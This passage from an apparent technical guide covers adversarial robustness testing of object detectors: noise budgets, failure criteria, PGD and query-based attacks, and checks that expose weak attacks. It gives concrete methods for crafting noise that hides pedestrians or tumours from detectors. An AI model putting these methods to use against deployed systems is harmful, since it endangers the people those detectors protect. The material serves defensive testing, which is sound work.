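Some papers state a Euclidean budget on a scale from 0 to 1. To compare it with a budget in grey levels, the tester can work out the average change if the attack uses the whole budget. For an image of n numbers, the root-mean-square change is

255 × ε / √n grey levels.

A 300 × 300 colour image holds 270,000 numbers, whose square root is about 520. A Euclidean budget of 3 therefore allows an average change of 255 × 3 / 520 = 1.47 grey levels. A 1024 × 1024 colour image holds 3,145,728 numbers, whose square root is about 1,774, so a budget of 1 allows an average change of 0.14 grey levels. The first budget is three times the second but allows about ten times the average change.

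This average does not limit the change to any one pixel. An attacker could use the whole budget of 3 to turn three black pixels white, because this changes nine values (three per pixel) by 1 each, and √9 = 3. The attacker could also concentrate the budget on a patch of 30 × 30 pixels, where the change would average 14.7 grey levels. A maximum-change budget of 1.47 grey levels allows neither. The conversion roughly compares the strength of two tests, but a detector that passes one may still fail the other.

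Robustness under a Euclidean budget guarantees robustness under a maximum-change budget if the Euclidean budget is large enough. On a 640 × 640 colour image, a perturbation that changes every value by 4 grey levels has a Euclidean norm of 4/255 × √1,228,800 = 17.4 on the 0-to-1 scale. A detector that withstands every perturbation up to that norm therefore also withstands every perturbation with a maximum change of 4 grey levels. The Euclidean budgets of 1 and 3 above are far smaller, so results at those budgets don't establish robustness to a maximum change of 4 grey levels.

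### Resizing, rounding and compression

Most detectors resize an image before processing it, and noise computed at one size may not work at another. Winter and colleagues tried AFOG, an attack that resizes each photograph and computes noise on the resized copy. With a maximum change of 30 grey levels, AFOG reduced DETR's mAP to 13.23 percent on those copies. When they returned the altered copies to their original sizes, mAP rose to 66.56 percent, compared with 80.3 percent on clean photographs.

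Resizing usually calculates each new pixel from several old ones, so fine patterns tend to disappear. For example, if two neighbouring values change by +30 and −30, their average stays the same.

Winter and colleagues left AFOG out of their main comparison for this reason. But the higher figure does not show that DETR is safe from noise in the original file, because AFOG computed its noise for the resized copy. An attacker who knows that the software will resize the file can include resizing in the computation and search for noise that survives it, so a test of noise in stored files should do the same.

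Saving an image as an 8-bit file rounds every pixel value to a whole number, which removes the faintest noise. If an attack changes a value from 120 to 120.4, the saved file stores 120. A perturbation that changes every value by less than half a grey level therefore leaves the file identical to the original. A change of 0.6 becomes a full grey level, which exceeds a budget of 0.6. For noise in a file, maximum-change budgets should therefore be whole numbers, starting at 1. Inside the software, pixel values are usually fractions after resizing and rescaling, so smaller changes can reach the network.

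A small average change can still survive rounding. If the Euclidean budget of 1 is spread evenly over a 1024 × 1024 image, each value changes by 0.14 grey levels, and rounding removes the change. An attacker could instead use the same budget to change about 65,000 values, or 2 percent of them, by one full grey level each, and all of those changes would remain in the file.

The effect of lossy compression is harder to predict. The third part of HEART's tutorial uses JPEG compression as a defence because it can remove manipulations too faint to see. If the deployed system compresses its images after the point where an attacker could alter them, the test also has to compress its images after adding the noise.

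The safest procedure is to process the test image the same way as a real one. For noise in a stored file, the tester saves the altered image in the system's own file format, reads it back, measures the change, and runs the complete detector, including its resizing. The clean images go through the same steps at level 0, since saving and resizing alone may cause the detector to miss some objects. HEART's tutorial instead resizes drone photographs to 800 × 800 pixels, scales the pixel values to between 0 and 1, and then adds the noise without rounding. This represents an attacker who has broken into the software rather than edited a file.

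### Choosing the levels

Epsilon values that double, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels, cover a wide range in a few runs and are closest together at the low end, where many networks fail. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports attacks on networks that identify bird species from photographs. With ordinary training, one network's accuracy fell from 73.7 percent on clean images to 0.15 percent at 1 grey level. After training on attacked images, the same type of network scored 34.6 percent on clean images but declined more slowly, to 27.8, 22.2, 13.4 and 4.6 percent at 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels.

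A detector's figures will differ from those of these classifiers, but a test that begins at 10 grey levels could miss most of such a decline. *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2020) includes such a test. A FactSheet is a record of how developers built and tested an AI model, and the paper's FactSheet for an object detector uses levels of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. A detector that starts to fail at 2 grey levels could look the same on that scale as one that starts to fail at 9.

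After the first sweep, the tester can add the whole-number levels between the last one the detector passed and the first one it failed. If the detector passes at 4 and fails at 8, the tester adds 5, 6 and 7. If it fails at 1, the result is a failure threshold of at most 1, because an 8-bit file cannot store a smaller change.

The highest noise level tested should be above the requirement. If the hospital requires a detector to withstand noise of up to 8 grey levels and tests nothing higher, a detector that barely passes looks the same as one with a wide margin. But if the noise must go unnoticed, there is little reason to test far above the level at which people can see it.

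Redgrave and Czajka measured this level in an online trial. They asked 330 people to say whether each of 50 images had been altered. The images were ten bird photographs, each in a clean version and four versions with noise of up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 grey levels. People mostly missed the smallest changes. They spotted noise of 4 grey levels or more most of the time, and noise of 8 grey levels more than 80 percent of the time. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that noise of 8 grey levels may be too noticeable to count as a successful attack.

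The trial probably made the noise easier to spot than it would be in practice. The participants knew what to look for, had seen examples, and could compare versions of the same photograph. Four in five of the images were altered, so someone who answered "altered" every time would have identified every altered image. The images were only 224 × 224 pixels, and a radiologist viewing a larger scan may notice more or less. The trial supports 8 grey levels as a first guess for the top of the range, with 16 as a margin, but the hospital needs its own trial with radiologists.

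A team can also estimate visibility by computer with LPIPS, which passes the original and altered images through a trained network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. LPIPS ranks attacks differently from the maximum-change norm. In Winter and colleagues' measurements, CAA at its lower setting changed pixels by up to 43.5 grey levels, compared with 30 for EBAD at an epsilon of 30, but its LPIPS score was 0.13, compared with 0.40 for EBAD. A few large changes can be less conspicuous than moderate changes across the whole image. The Euclidean norm gave nearly the same ranking as LPIPS, reversing only Phantom Sponges and the stronger version of CAA.

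The earlier example is weaker evidence. In it, OSFD had the smallest maximum change but scored higher on LPIPS than EBAD with a maximum change of 10. Winter and colleagues measured OSFD's maximum change on the resized image, but its LPIPS score and Euclidean norm after returning the image to its original size. The photographs are at most 500 pixels on a side, so changing every value by OSFD's maximum of 7 would give a Euclidean norm of at most about 6,060, but the measured norm was about 8,000. The resizing must have added much of the difference, and may also account for part of the LPIPS score.

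Winter and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that changes are hardly visible below an LPIPS score of 0.2 and clearly visible above 0.3. They base this on their own inspection of the images and say that a proper limit would need a separate study. Scores also vary between images, with a standard deviation of 0.13 around the mean of 0.31 for the stronger version of CAA. LPIPS is worth reporting for each image alongside epsilon, but the evidence does not yet support using it as the budget.

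### What counts as a failure

The same detector outputs can give a low or a high failure rate, depending on the confidence threshold. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, computed a patterned patch for each of eleven models and pasted it digitally onto people in photographs. For the six detectors among them, they then varied only the confidence threshold. The table gives the percentage of people whom each detector lost:

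| Detector | At 0.1 | At the usual threshold | At the highest threshold tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 67.2 | 78.3 (at 0.5) | 83.8 (at 0.7) |
| YOLO26s | 40.7 | 65.3 (at 0.5) | 67.9 (at 0.7) |
| RT-DETRv2 | 34.7 | 61.9 (at 0.5) | 68.6 (at 0.7) |
| YOLO-World | 11.1 | 18.2 (at 0.3) | 23.1 (at 0.4) |
| GDINO-Tiny | 4.5 | 63.6 (at 0.3) | 81.2 (at 0.4) |
| GDINO-Base | 3.6 | 54.9 (at 0.3) | 77.4 (at 0.4) |

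GDINO-Tiny, a small version of a detector that finds objects named in a text prompt, lost 4.5 percent of people at a score threshold of 0.1 and 81.2 percent at 0.4. The attack lowers scores, and a person whose score drops from 0.8 to 0.2 still counts as found at 0.1 but not at 0.3. The ranking of detectors also changed with the threshold. Both GDINO versions lost fewer people than YOLO-World at 0.1 but about three times as many at 0.3.

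A patch has no epsilon limit, so these percentages do not correspond to any noise level. Faint noise that lowers confidence scores would make the result depend on the threshold in the same way, though the size of the effect could differ.

The test should use the threshold of the deployed detector. A threshold of 0.1 isn't necessarily better, because it also lets through more false detections, which Liang and colleagues did not count. Recording the best remaining score for each object lets the team estimate the effect of another threshold later, provided the attack runs to its full length instead of stopping as soon as the score falls below the current threshold.

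The IoU limit can matter just as much. Liang and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images and can give an object's position as text. When they raised the limit from 0.5 to 0.9, the failure rate of Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 20.1 to 95.6 percent. The rate for InternVL3-2B rose only from 57.7 to 62.8 percent, because most of its failures were missing boxes, which fail at any limit. Qwen3-VL-2B therefore looks much more robust than InternVL3-2B at 0.5 but much less robust at 0.9. A team that uses the box to estimate distance should derive the limit from the distance error it can accept.

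Published success rates add another difficulty because each attack tends to define success differently. Winter and colleagues point out that EBAD succeeds when the detector gives the object the attacker's chosen label with an IoU above 0.3. ASC, an attack that alters pixels around an object's outline, uses an IoU limit of 0.5 and a confidence threshold that depends on the detector, so its success rates can't be compared with EBAD's.

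Counting boxes is simpler than matching them to objects, but it can hide failures. One measure in the FactSheet, "detection stability", is the share of noisy images that have the same number of boxes as the clean image. Richards and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of a person and a teddy bear. After noise is added, the detector labels the bear a dog, but there are still two boxes, so the image counts as stable.

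For computed noise, the FactSheet requires only that the detector return at least as many boxes as it did without the noise. If the detector loses two pedestrians and adds three false boxes elsewhere, the image passes. An attack that fills the image with false boxes could produce a perfect score.

The FactSheet has two other measures that catch some of these cases. One compares the sets of labels, and gives the relabelled bear a score of 0.33. It would miss the loss of one pedestrian out of two, because the label "person" remains in the set. The other compares the total area inside boxes before and after. If a car's box covers 30,000 pixels and a distant pedestrian's covers 600, losing the pedestrian still gives a score of 30,000 / 30,600 = 0.98. All three measures together can miss the loss of a small pedestrian when another person is still detected. The tester needs to match boxes to objects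 one by one, and count false detections separately so that they can't offset missed objects.

Recording the kind of failure is also worthwhile. Winter and colleagues use one score that measures whether the detector finds objects, regardless of label, and another that measures the share of objects found with the right label. EBAD lowered YOLOv3's first score by 19.5 percent and its second by 51.0 percent. The larger drop in the second is expected because EBAD attacks labels. The second score uses only the most confident box on each object. If that box is labeled "truck" and a less confident one is correctly labeled "car", the score counts an error, while the criterion in the hospital's specification would count the car as found.

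Liang and colleagues divide failures into missing boxes, boxes on the patch, and boxes somewhere else. GDINO-Tiny lost about the same share of people in ordinary photographs (63.6 percent) as in street images from Waymo's cars (62.1 percent). But the share with no box was 49.4 percent in the photographs and only 8.8 percent in the street images, where misplaced boxes made up most of the failures. They consider misplaced boxes more dangerous because a system can flag an empty output. This is true when the system has other evidence that a person is there, but on an open road an empty output is normal, so a missing box is just as hard to flag as a misplaced one.

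### Which objects to include

Most attack studies leave out objects that the detector already misses in the clean image, since noise can't make it lose them. Liang and colleagues include only people whom the model still finds with a plain grey patch in the same position, which separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the person. For faint noise, the clean run at level 0 serves as the control.

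A failure rate that leaves out objects missed at level 0 can make a weak detector look better than it is. RT-DETRv2 found 94.2 percent of the people in the clean COCO photographs but only 65.8 percent of those in the Waymo images, so a failure rate for the Waymo images would leave out about a third of the people. The specification should require both the share of objects found at level 0 and the share of those lost at each higher level.

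The sample must also resemble the images that the requirement covers. To simplify the comparison, Liang and colleagues used only photographs with exactly one person, which left 777 of the 5,000 COCO images, and removed the Waymo images taken at night. The sample for a car that must stop for pedestrians at night needs to include night images, groups of people, and people about 39 pixels high, the size at 44 metres in the earlier example. The number of objects needed depends on the failure limit and how certain the team wants to be.

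The test also needs a reference to compare the detector's output with. HEART's tutorial uses the detector's own output on clean images, keeping only boxes with a confidence above 0.9. The mAP on clean images is then 1 by construction, and the score on noisy images measures how much the output changes rather than how accurate it is. If the detector mistakes a tree for a person in the clean image and noise removes the error, the score gets worse. The 0.9 threshold also excludes less confident detections, which noise would probably remove first. Human annotations avoid both problems but take time to draw.

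For models that take a text prompt, the specification should include the exact wording. Liang and colleagues' patch defeated MiniCPM-V 4.6, another vision-language model, in 9.2 percent of images when they used the same prompt as when computing the patch. The rate was 42.7 percent when they changed "Locate the person" to "Identify the person" and slightly altered the instructions about the output.

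### Tools for running the test

The US Department of Defense funds a set of open-source test tools through its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). Three of them cover much of the work:

- HEART, which IBM Research develops, supplies intended noise. HEART's introduction describes it as a selection of methods from the larger Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, with guides for defence test engineers.
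- NRTK, the Natural Robustness Toolkit, supplies unintended noise. According to NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, ordinary image-editing libraries can rotate an image or add noise, but they do not model the physics of a particular sensor, as NRTK does.
- MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering) supplies no noise. It defines a common format for models, data sets and measures, so that tools from different developers work together.

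With MAITE, a tester passes the detector, the images, the performance measure and the source of noise to one evaluation function. The tester can replace an attack from HEART with fog or blur from NRTK without changing the other inputs, which makes it easier to apply the same failure criterion to both kinds of noise. HEART also has a measure that reports accuracy with and without the attack, along with the average change the attack made to the images. Individual images can exceed the budget even when the average doesn't, so the tester still needs the maximum change.

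NRTK suits a threshold search because it can increase one disturbance in controlled steps. Kitware, which maintains NRTK, recommends such sweeps in *NAML 2026* (2026) for finding the limits of reliable performance without the cost of collecting new images in the field.

NRTK's *Validation and Trust* page, last updated in February 2026, calls the results "indicative rather than authoritative" and rules out using them for certification or as the only validation of a model. By then the developers had checked that the software calculates its effects correctly, but they were still comparing those effects with real degraded images. They also warn that applying disturbances one after another may not reproduce conditions in which they occur together. For example, blurring an image after adding sensor noise smooths the noise away, whereas real fog blurs the light before it reaches the sensor, which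 then adds noise. If a test combines disturbances, the specification should state the order in which they are applied.

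## Testing with intended noise

At each noise level in the specification, the tester has to find out whether any allowed change makes the detector fail. Trying every change is impossible. With a budget of 8 grey levels, most of the 1,228,800 numbers in a 640 × 640 image can each take 17 values, so the number of allowed images has about 1.5 million digits. The tester instead runs an attack, which searches the allowed changes for one that makes the detector fail. If the search is poor, the detector will seem to withstand more noise than it does.

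### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks that use the model's internals are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD uses a loss, a single number that measures how far the detector's output is from a chosen target. Developers train a detector by adjusting its parameters to lower the loss on labelled images, whereas PGD keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image. To do this, it uses the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each number in the image were increased slightly on its own. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient.

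For a maximum-change budget, the update is

δₜ₊₁ = P(δₜ + α · sign(∇L(x + δₜ))).

Here δₜ is the perturbation after t steps, α is the step size, L is the loss and ∇L its gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, and P is the projection back into the allowed range. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, define that range by two limits: no value may move more than ε from the original, and none may leave the scale from 0 to 255. A run goes as follows:

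1. Set the starting perturbation to zero, or to random values between −ε and ε.
2. Run the detector on the altered image and compute the loss and its gradient.
3. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss, or in the direction that lowers it if the target is a wrong output that the tester wants to produce.
4. Cut any change larger than ε back to ε, and any pixel value outside 0 to 255 back to the nearer end.
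5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, keeping the most damaging image so far.
6. Save that image and test it on the complete detector, as the specification sets out.

With an epsilon of 8 and a step size of 2, a pixel value that starts at 120 rises to 122, 124, 126 and 128 if the gradient stays positive. A fifth step would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. A value that starts at 252 can rise only to 255.

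Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, compared attack step sizes of ε/10, ε/4, ε/2 and ε, and found ε/4 the most damaging. If ε is 8 and the attack starts from zero noise, a step of 8 limits each change to −8, 0 or 8. A step of 2 allows nine values, so the search can make finer adjustments.

For a Euclidean budget, the tester usually moves along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if its norm exceeds the budget. The earlier perturbation of 3, −4 and 0 has a norm of 5, so with a budget of 2 the projection multiplies it by 2/5, giving 1.2, −1.6 and 0.

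Parts of a detector such as NMS block this calculation, because a yes-or-no choice to keep or delete a box gives no useful gradient. The attacks in *AdROD* (2026), a paper on defending self-driving cars' detectors, therefore work on the candidate boxes before NMS. Software can compute gradients through resizing, however. Zhang and Wang did this to compute noise for 300 × 300 images with a version of YOLOv3 that takes 416 × 416 images.

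### Matching the loss to the failure

PGD causes whatever failure its loss rewards. A detector's training loss usually has three parts, which measure errors in judging whether a candidate box contains an object (the objectness loss), where the box is (the box loss) and which class the object belongs to (the class loss). Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, used these parts to build a family of attacks called TOG (Targeted Objectness Gradient). TOG covers every row of this table except displacement, for which Zhang and Wang and Li and colleagues raise the box loss:

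| Failure of concern | Target output | What the attack does |
|---|---|---|
| Vanished objects | An image with no objects | Lowers the objectness loss |
| Invented objects | An image with no objects | Raises the objectness loss |
| Mislabelled objects | The same boxes with labels the attacker chose | Lowers the full loss |
| Displaced boxes | The correct boxes | Raises the box loss |
| Any error | The correct objects | Raises the full loss |

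An attack can hide objects by lowering a loss that measures how far the detector's output is from an empty result, or invent objects by raising the same loss. For detectors without a separate objectness score, the attack can lower or raise the class scores instead.

DAG (Dense Adversary Generation), the attack that Xie and colleagues used against Faster R-CNN, works on the class scores alone. For each proposed region that contains an object, it picks a wrong class at random. It then lowers the sum, over all these regions, of the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score. The formula that Chow and colleagues give for DAG has no projection, so a tester who wants a result at a stated epsilon has to add one. DAG also needs region proposals, which one-stage detectors such as YOLO don't produce, while TOG works on both one-stage and two-stage detectors.

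An attack on one part of a detector's output often damages the others. Zhang and Wang attacked SSD, a one-stage detector, and found that noise computed from the class loss also made the boxes less accurate, while noise computed from the box loss also caused wrong labels. They attribute this to both outputs depending on the same underlying network and to NMS using scores and positions together. But the gradients of the two losses often pointed in different directions, so the noise that most damages the labels is usually not the noise that most damages the boxes.

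No single loss gives the strongest attack on every detector. On an ordinary SSD with a budget of 8 grey levels, Zhang and Wang's attack on the box loss left an mAP of 0.0 and their attack on the class loss left 1.5. Li and colleagues attacked a Faster R-CNN that they had trained on attacked images, and there the box loss was much weaker, leaving an mAP of 40.3 compared with 19.0 for the class loss. Both teams counted a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5, so boxes that moved but stayed above that limit did not lower the score. If the vehicle uses the box to estimate distance, the box loss deserves more weight than these scores alone would give it.

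To measure the threshold of a single object, such as one pedestrian, the loss should include every candidate box that could still count as a detection of that pedestrian. Otherwise the attack may suppress the best box while a neighbouring box still detects the pedestrian. The attack should also target one object at a time, because noise that has to hide five people at once may need a larger epsilon to hide one of them than noise made for that person alone.

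The tester should then apply the failure criterion in the specification, not the attack's measure of success. Chow and colleagues count an object as vanished only if no box of any class covers it. A pedestrian labeled as a dog has not vanished by that measure, but this is a detection failure for a car that must brake for pedestrians.

### Testing without access to the model

If a supplier refuses to release a detector's internals, or the team wants to know what an outsider could do, the simplest method is transfer. The tester computes noise against an available detector, called a surrogate, and applies it to the detector under test.

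How well noise transfers depends heavily on the attack and on the pair of detectors. In Chow and colleagues' tests, TOG noise computed against Faster R-CNN lowered the mAP of a version of SSD only from 76.11 to 75.80, while noise computed against a larger version of SSD lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 67.37 to 35.98. All three detectors use the same type of network to extract features, so that similarity does not ensure transfer. OSFD, an attack designed to transfer, did far better in Winter and colleagues' benchmark, where noise computed against YOLOv3 lowered DETR's mAP by 89.5 percent. Nguyen and colleagues found that noise computed with four surrogate detectors did more damage to detectors it had not targeted than noise computed with two.

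The tester may also be able to submit images to the detector and use its outputs to improve the noise. Estimating the gradient by changing one colour value at a time would take about 1.2 million runs for a 640 × 640 image. At 0.03 seconds per run, one step of PGD would take about ten hours. Practical methods use far fewer queries. Nguyen and colleagues allowed ten per image, arguing that the 5,000 to 100,000 used in some papers would expose a real attacker. A team testing its own detector doesn't need to avoid detection, so it can use as many queries as its computing time allows.

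Evolutionary search uses queries without estimating a gradient. McIntyre-Garcia, Heymans and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Minimalist Adversarial Perturbations to Test Object-Detection Models*, designed a method called TM-EVO that tries to hide every object in an image with as little noise as possible. It starts with 32 copies of the image, each with different random noise, and gives each copy a score with three parts:

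- the average confidence of the detected objects;
- the number of changed pixels, as a share of the pixels inside the original boxes;
- the Euclidean distance from the original image.

In each round, TM-EVO keeps the copy with the lowest score and creates the others by combining earlier copies and changing some pixels at random. It also tries restoring changed pixels to their original values, and keeps the restored version if this reduces the noise without changing the average confidence. At first, the two measures of noise have weights of 0.9 in the score and confidence has a weight of 0.1. Whenever ten rounds pass without improvement, the weight on confidence rises by 5 percent and the other two fall by 5 percent, so the search accepts more noise. It stops after at most 400 rounds, or about 12,800 runs of the detector per image.

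McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues tested TM-EVO on ten photographs with DETR and Faster R-CNN, repeating each run five times. Both TM-EVO and EvoAttack, the earlier method it builds on, succeeded every time. TM-EVO changed 60.8 percent fewer pixels on average than EvoAttack and took about the same time overall. Its changes were 30.9 percent smaller in Euclidean distance for Faster R-CNN, but for DETR they were about the same on one set of photographs and 10.2 percent larger on the other.

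Two details limit the use of these results for finding the epsilon at which detections begin to fail. The search ends when no object has a confidence above 0.9, so a pedestrian who still scores 0.85 counts as hidden, even though a detector with a threshold of 0.25 would report them. TM-EVO also minimizes the number of changed pixels and the Euclidean distance, not the largest change to any pixel value. A tester who wants to cap that change at a set number of grey levels would have to add the cap to the search.

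Another evolutionary search shows that the noise need not be near the object it affects. In *Butterfly Effect Attack*, Doan, Yüksel and Cheng (2022) altered only the right half of photographs taken from cars and looked for errors on the left. Their search had three goals: small noise, large changes in the detections, and a long distance between the noise and the objects. It kept a range of solutions with different trade-offs among these goals instead of combining them into one score. With 101 candidates and 100 rounds, it needed about 10,000 runs per image.

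Doan and colleagues trained 25 copies each of YOLOv5 and DETR from different random starting points and attacked each copy on 16 images, adding noise to only half of each image. In the untouched half, boxes changed size, objects vanished and objects that weren't there appeared. Occasionally the noise made the detector find an object it had missed. A test that alters only the pixels on an object may therefore miss some failures. DETR was easier to disturb than YOLOv5, and Doan and colleagues suggest that this is because transformers can connect any two regions of an image directly. Their gradient-free search does not show that YOLOv5 is safe from distant noise, because 10,000 attempts cover very little of the allowed range.

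### How a weak attack makes a detector look robust

If an attack fails, either the detector is robust or the attack is weak, and the failure rate alone does not show which. A clear example is Winter and colleagues' comparison of two YOLOv3 implementations, in which the attack was TOG and the second implementation came from MMDetection, a widely used open-source collection of detectors. The table shows the mAP that remained under each version of the attack:

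| Version of TOG | TOG's own YOLOv3 | MMDetection's YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.72 | 75.84 |
| Any error | 1.88 | 59.47 |
| Vanished objects | 17.22 | 66.87 |
| Invented objects | 37.09 | 68.15 |
| Mislabelled as the likeliest wrong class | 20.53 | 70.24 |
| Mislabelled as the least likely class | 16.44 | 69.68 |

The noise in these images was computed against the other implementation, so the attack was not white-box for the MMDetection version, which kept more than three-quarters of its mAP. A team that tested only the MMDetection version might wrongly report that it withstands a strong white-box attack. When Winter and colleagues computed OSFD's noise against that version itself, its mAP fell by 91.3 percent, to about 7. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote TOG to attack MMDetection's YOLOv3 directly, and ten steps lowered its mAP by about 60 percent on a different set of photographs.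 The MMDetection version was therefore not robust, and the tester has to compute the noise against the exact copy that will be in service.

Changing the input size alone can weaken an attack on the same detector. Chow and colleagues computed noise against YOLOv3 at 416 × 416 pixels, which reduced its mAP to 0.56%. When they resized the altered images and ran the detector at 352 × 352, its mAP was 25.26%.

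Weak settings can mislead in the same way even when the attack has full access. AARD, a defended version of SSD, had a reported mAP of 41.5 under attack at a budget of 8 grey levels. Li and colleagues repeated the test with the developers' code and trained model. They changed only the step size, from 8 grey levels to 2, and the mAP fell to 0.7. An undefended SSD scored 1.3 under the same attack. AARD includes a component meant to tell attacked images from clean ones, but Li and colleagues found that it worked only against large changes and failed to detect a series of small steps.

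Image classifiers have a longer record of such corrections. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing with an accompanying tool, describes how two researchers retested more than 50 defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. Detectors have no equally established set of attacks. Li and colleagues decided against AutoAttack because it runs slowly on detectors and some of its attacks apply only to classification.

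### Checking the strength of the attack

A tester can catch many weak attacks with five checks. The easiest is to increase the number of steps until the failure rate stops rising. Zhang and Wang varied the number of steps at a budget of 8 grey levels. Within a few steps, the mAP of an ordinary SSD fell below that of versions trained on attacked images. It then approached zero, while the mAP of the trained versions stayed roughly level. Stopping too early would have made the ordinary detector look more robust. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, TOG's general attack removed 14.77 percent of YOLOv3's mAP with one step and about 60 percent with ten.

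If failures are still rising at the last step, the attack needs more steps. The number depends on the attack. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026), which presents a more robust version of SSD, used 40 steps for PGD, 50 for TOG and 100 for DAG, chosen so that each attack used its full budget on every model. If failures fall as the steps increase, the search is losing good solutions or optimizing the wrong objective. Nguyen and colleagues saw this with EBAD, which lowered YOLOv3's mAP by 25.75 percent after one query but only 21.97 percent after ten, while the average change to a pixel shrank from about 10 grey levels to about 5. Keeping the most damaging image from any step, instead of the last one, prevents this loss.

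A failure rate may level off only because the search is stuck. The tester should therefore restart the attack from several random points in the allowed range. If a single run has a 30 percent chance of finding a change that hides a particular pedestrian, five independent runs have a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent, of finding at least one. If each restart exposes new failures, there are probably more to find.

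Next, the tester should run attacks with several losses and keep the worst result for each object. Zhang and Wang tested a version of SSD that had an mAP of 51.9 on clean images. Under four attacks at 8 grey levels, it scored 43.6, 26.5, 23.7 and 17.2. The 43.6 came from RAP, an attack designed to disrupt region proposals, which SSD doesn't have. A team that used only RAP would have seen mAP fall by about one-sixth, while DAG cut it by two-thirds.

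Averaging results over attacks understates a detector's vulnerability, because an attacker can choose the most effective attack. For example, a tester might run three attacks on an image of ten pedestrians. The first hides pedestrians 1 to 4, the second hides 3 to 6, and the third hides only 7. The attacks hide three pedestrians on average, but seven of the ten are hidden by at least one attack. This count of seven suits a test of each object's threshold, but it does not show that a single altered image could hide all seven. To measure how many objects can be lost at once, the tester needs the single altered image in which the detector misses the most objects.

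Running the attack on a handful of images at a very large epsilon shows whether it works at all. With an epsilon of 128 grey levels, an attack can turn any image a uniform grey, because every pixel value from 0 to 255 differs from 128 by at most 128, and no detector can find a pedestrian in a blank image. If many correct detections survive at this level, the attack has failed, and its results at 4 or 8 grey levels are not evidence of robustness. The cause may be a simple mistake, such as an epsilon on the wrong pixel scale or a gradient that never reaches the image.

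Finally, noise computed against the detector itself should do at least as much damage as noise computed against another detector. Nguyen and colleagues used EBAD to attack seven detectors on 500 photographs, computing the noise against each in turn. For six detectors, the noise computed against the detector itself was clearly the most damaging. The exception was DETR, where it lowered mAP by 8.01 percent, while noise computed against RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, lowered it by 8.81 percent.

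Nguyen and colleagues conclude that DETR is relatively robust. But the direct attack had no advantage, which suggests that EBAD is weak against DETR. The 89.5 percent drop that OSFD caused with noise made using YOLOv3 supports this. The budgets were not identical, since Winter and colleagues' resizing also changed OSFD's images, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. An attack designed for older networks may work poorly on transformers. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, 2025) presents AFOG, an attack designed for transformers that learns which regions of the image are easiest to exploit.

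If the code is correct and a detector still fails the last two checks, it may have masked gradients, meaning that the gradient is zero or misleading even though damaging changes exist. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before detection. A slight change to a value of 120.5 does not affect the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. A change of 4 grey levels could still change which multiple the value rounds to and alter the result.

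Masked gradients can make a model look more robust than it is. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers that kept about 80 to 90 percent accuracy under standard PGD, although other attacks could break them completely. The developers of another defence reported 72 percent accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images, and *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) attributed part of that figure to masked gradients.

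The remedy depends on what hides the gradient. If it is a rounding step, the tester can replace that step with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient, then test the resulting image on the real detector. If it is a defence that adds random changes to each image, the tester can average the gradient over many random draws. Talluri suggests at least 50. Searches that rely only on queries don't use the gradient, so they are a useful cross-check even when the team has full access.

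Even after all five checks, the report should list the result and the attacks, losses, steps, step sizes and restarts used, so that others can try to find a stronger attack.

### What the computation costs

Strong attacks take a long time to run. On one graphics card, Winter and colleagues needed an average of 17 seconds per image for EBAD, 44 for OSFD and 84 for CAA. A test with 1,000 images, six noise levels above zero and three attacks requires 18,000 attack runs, which would take 85 hours at 17 seconds each. Five restarts would raise that to 425 hours, almost 18 days. Attacking each object separately would multiply the time by the number of objects per image.

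The choice of attack affects running time the most. Nguyen and colleagues ran ten steps of TOG on YOLOv3 in 0.85 seconds per image. At that speed, the 18,000 runs would take a little over four hours, or about 17 hours with 40 steps. Many teams can also split the images among several cards. Eight cards would cut the 85 hours to less than 11.

A team can save more time by not attacking an object at higher levels once it has failed at a lower one. Suppose that, at six rising levels, 1,000, 600, 400, 200, 100 and 50 images still contain an object that has not failed. The team then attacks 2,350 images per method instead of 6,000, which cuts the time from 85 hours to 33. The noise from one level is also a good starting point for the next.

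The team can run a fast attack on every image and use slower attacks only on objects that are still detected. Stopping each run as soon as detection fails also saves time, if the team does not need the final scores to judge other confidence thresholds.

Some shortcuts reduce the value of the evidence. Noise can be computed once and reused for every image, but it is then usually weaker than noise made for each image. Talluri's tool includes a screening measure that is about 30 times faster than an attack, based on how well a network separates the classes internally. Its developers validated it only on convolutional classifiers, an older type of network than transformers, so for a detector it could at most help decide which version to test first. Using a small sample is a safer shortcut for early work. Nguyen and colleagues used 500 of their 5,000 photographs to compare 49 pairs of detectors.

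The runs that take the most computation matter mainly for a detector that seems to pass. If the hospital allows 1 percent of tumours to be lost at 8 grey levels and a ten-step attack already hides 20 percent, the detector has failed, and a stronger attack can only make the result worse.

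## Testing with unintended noise

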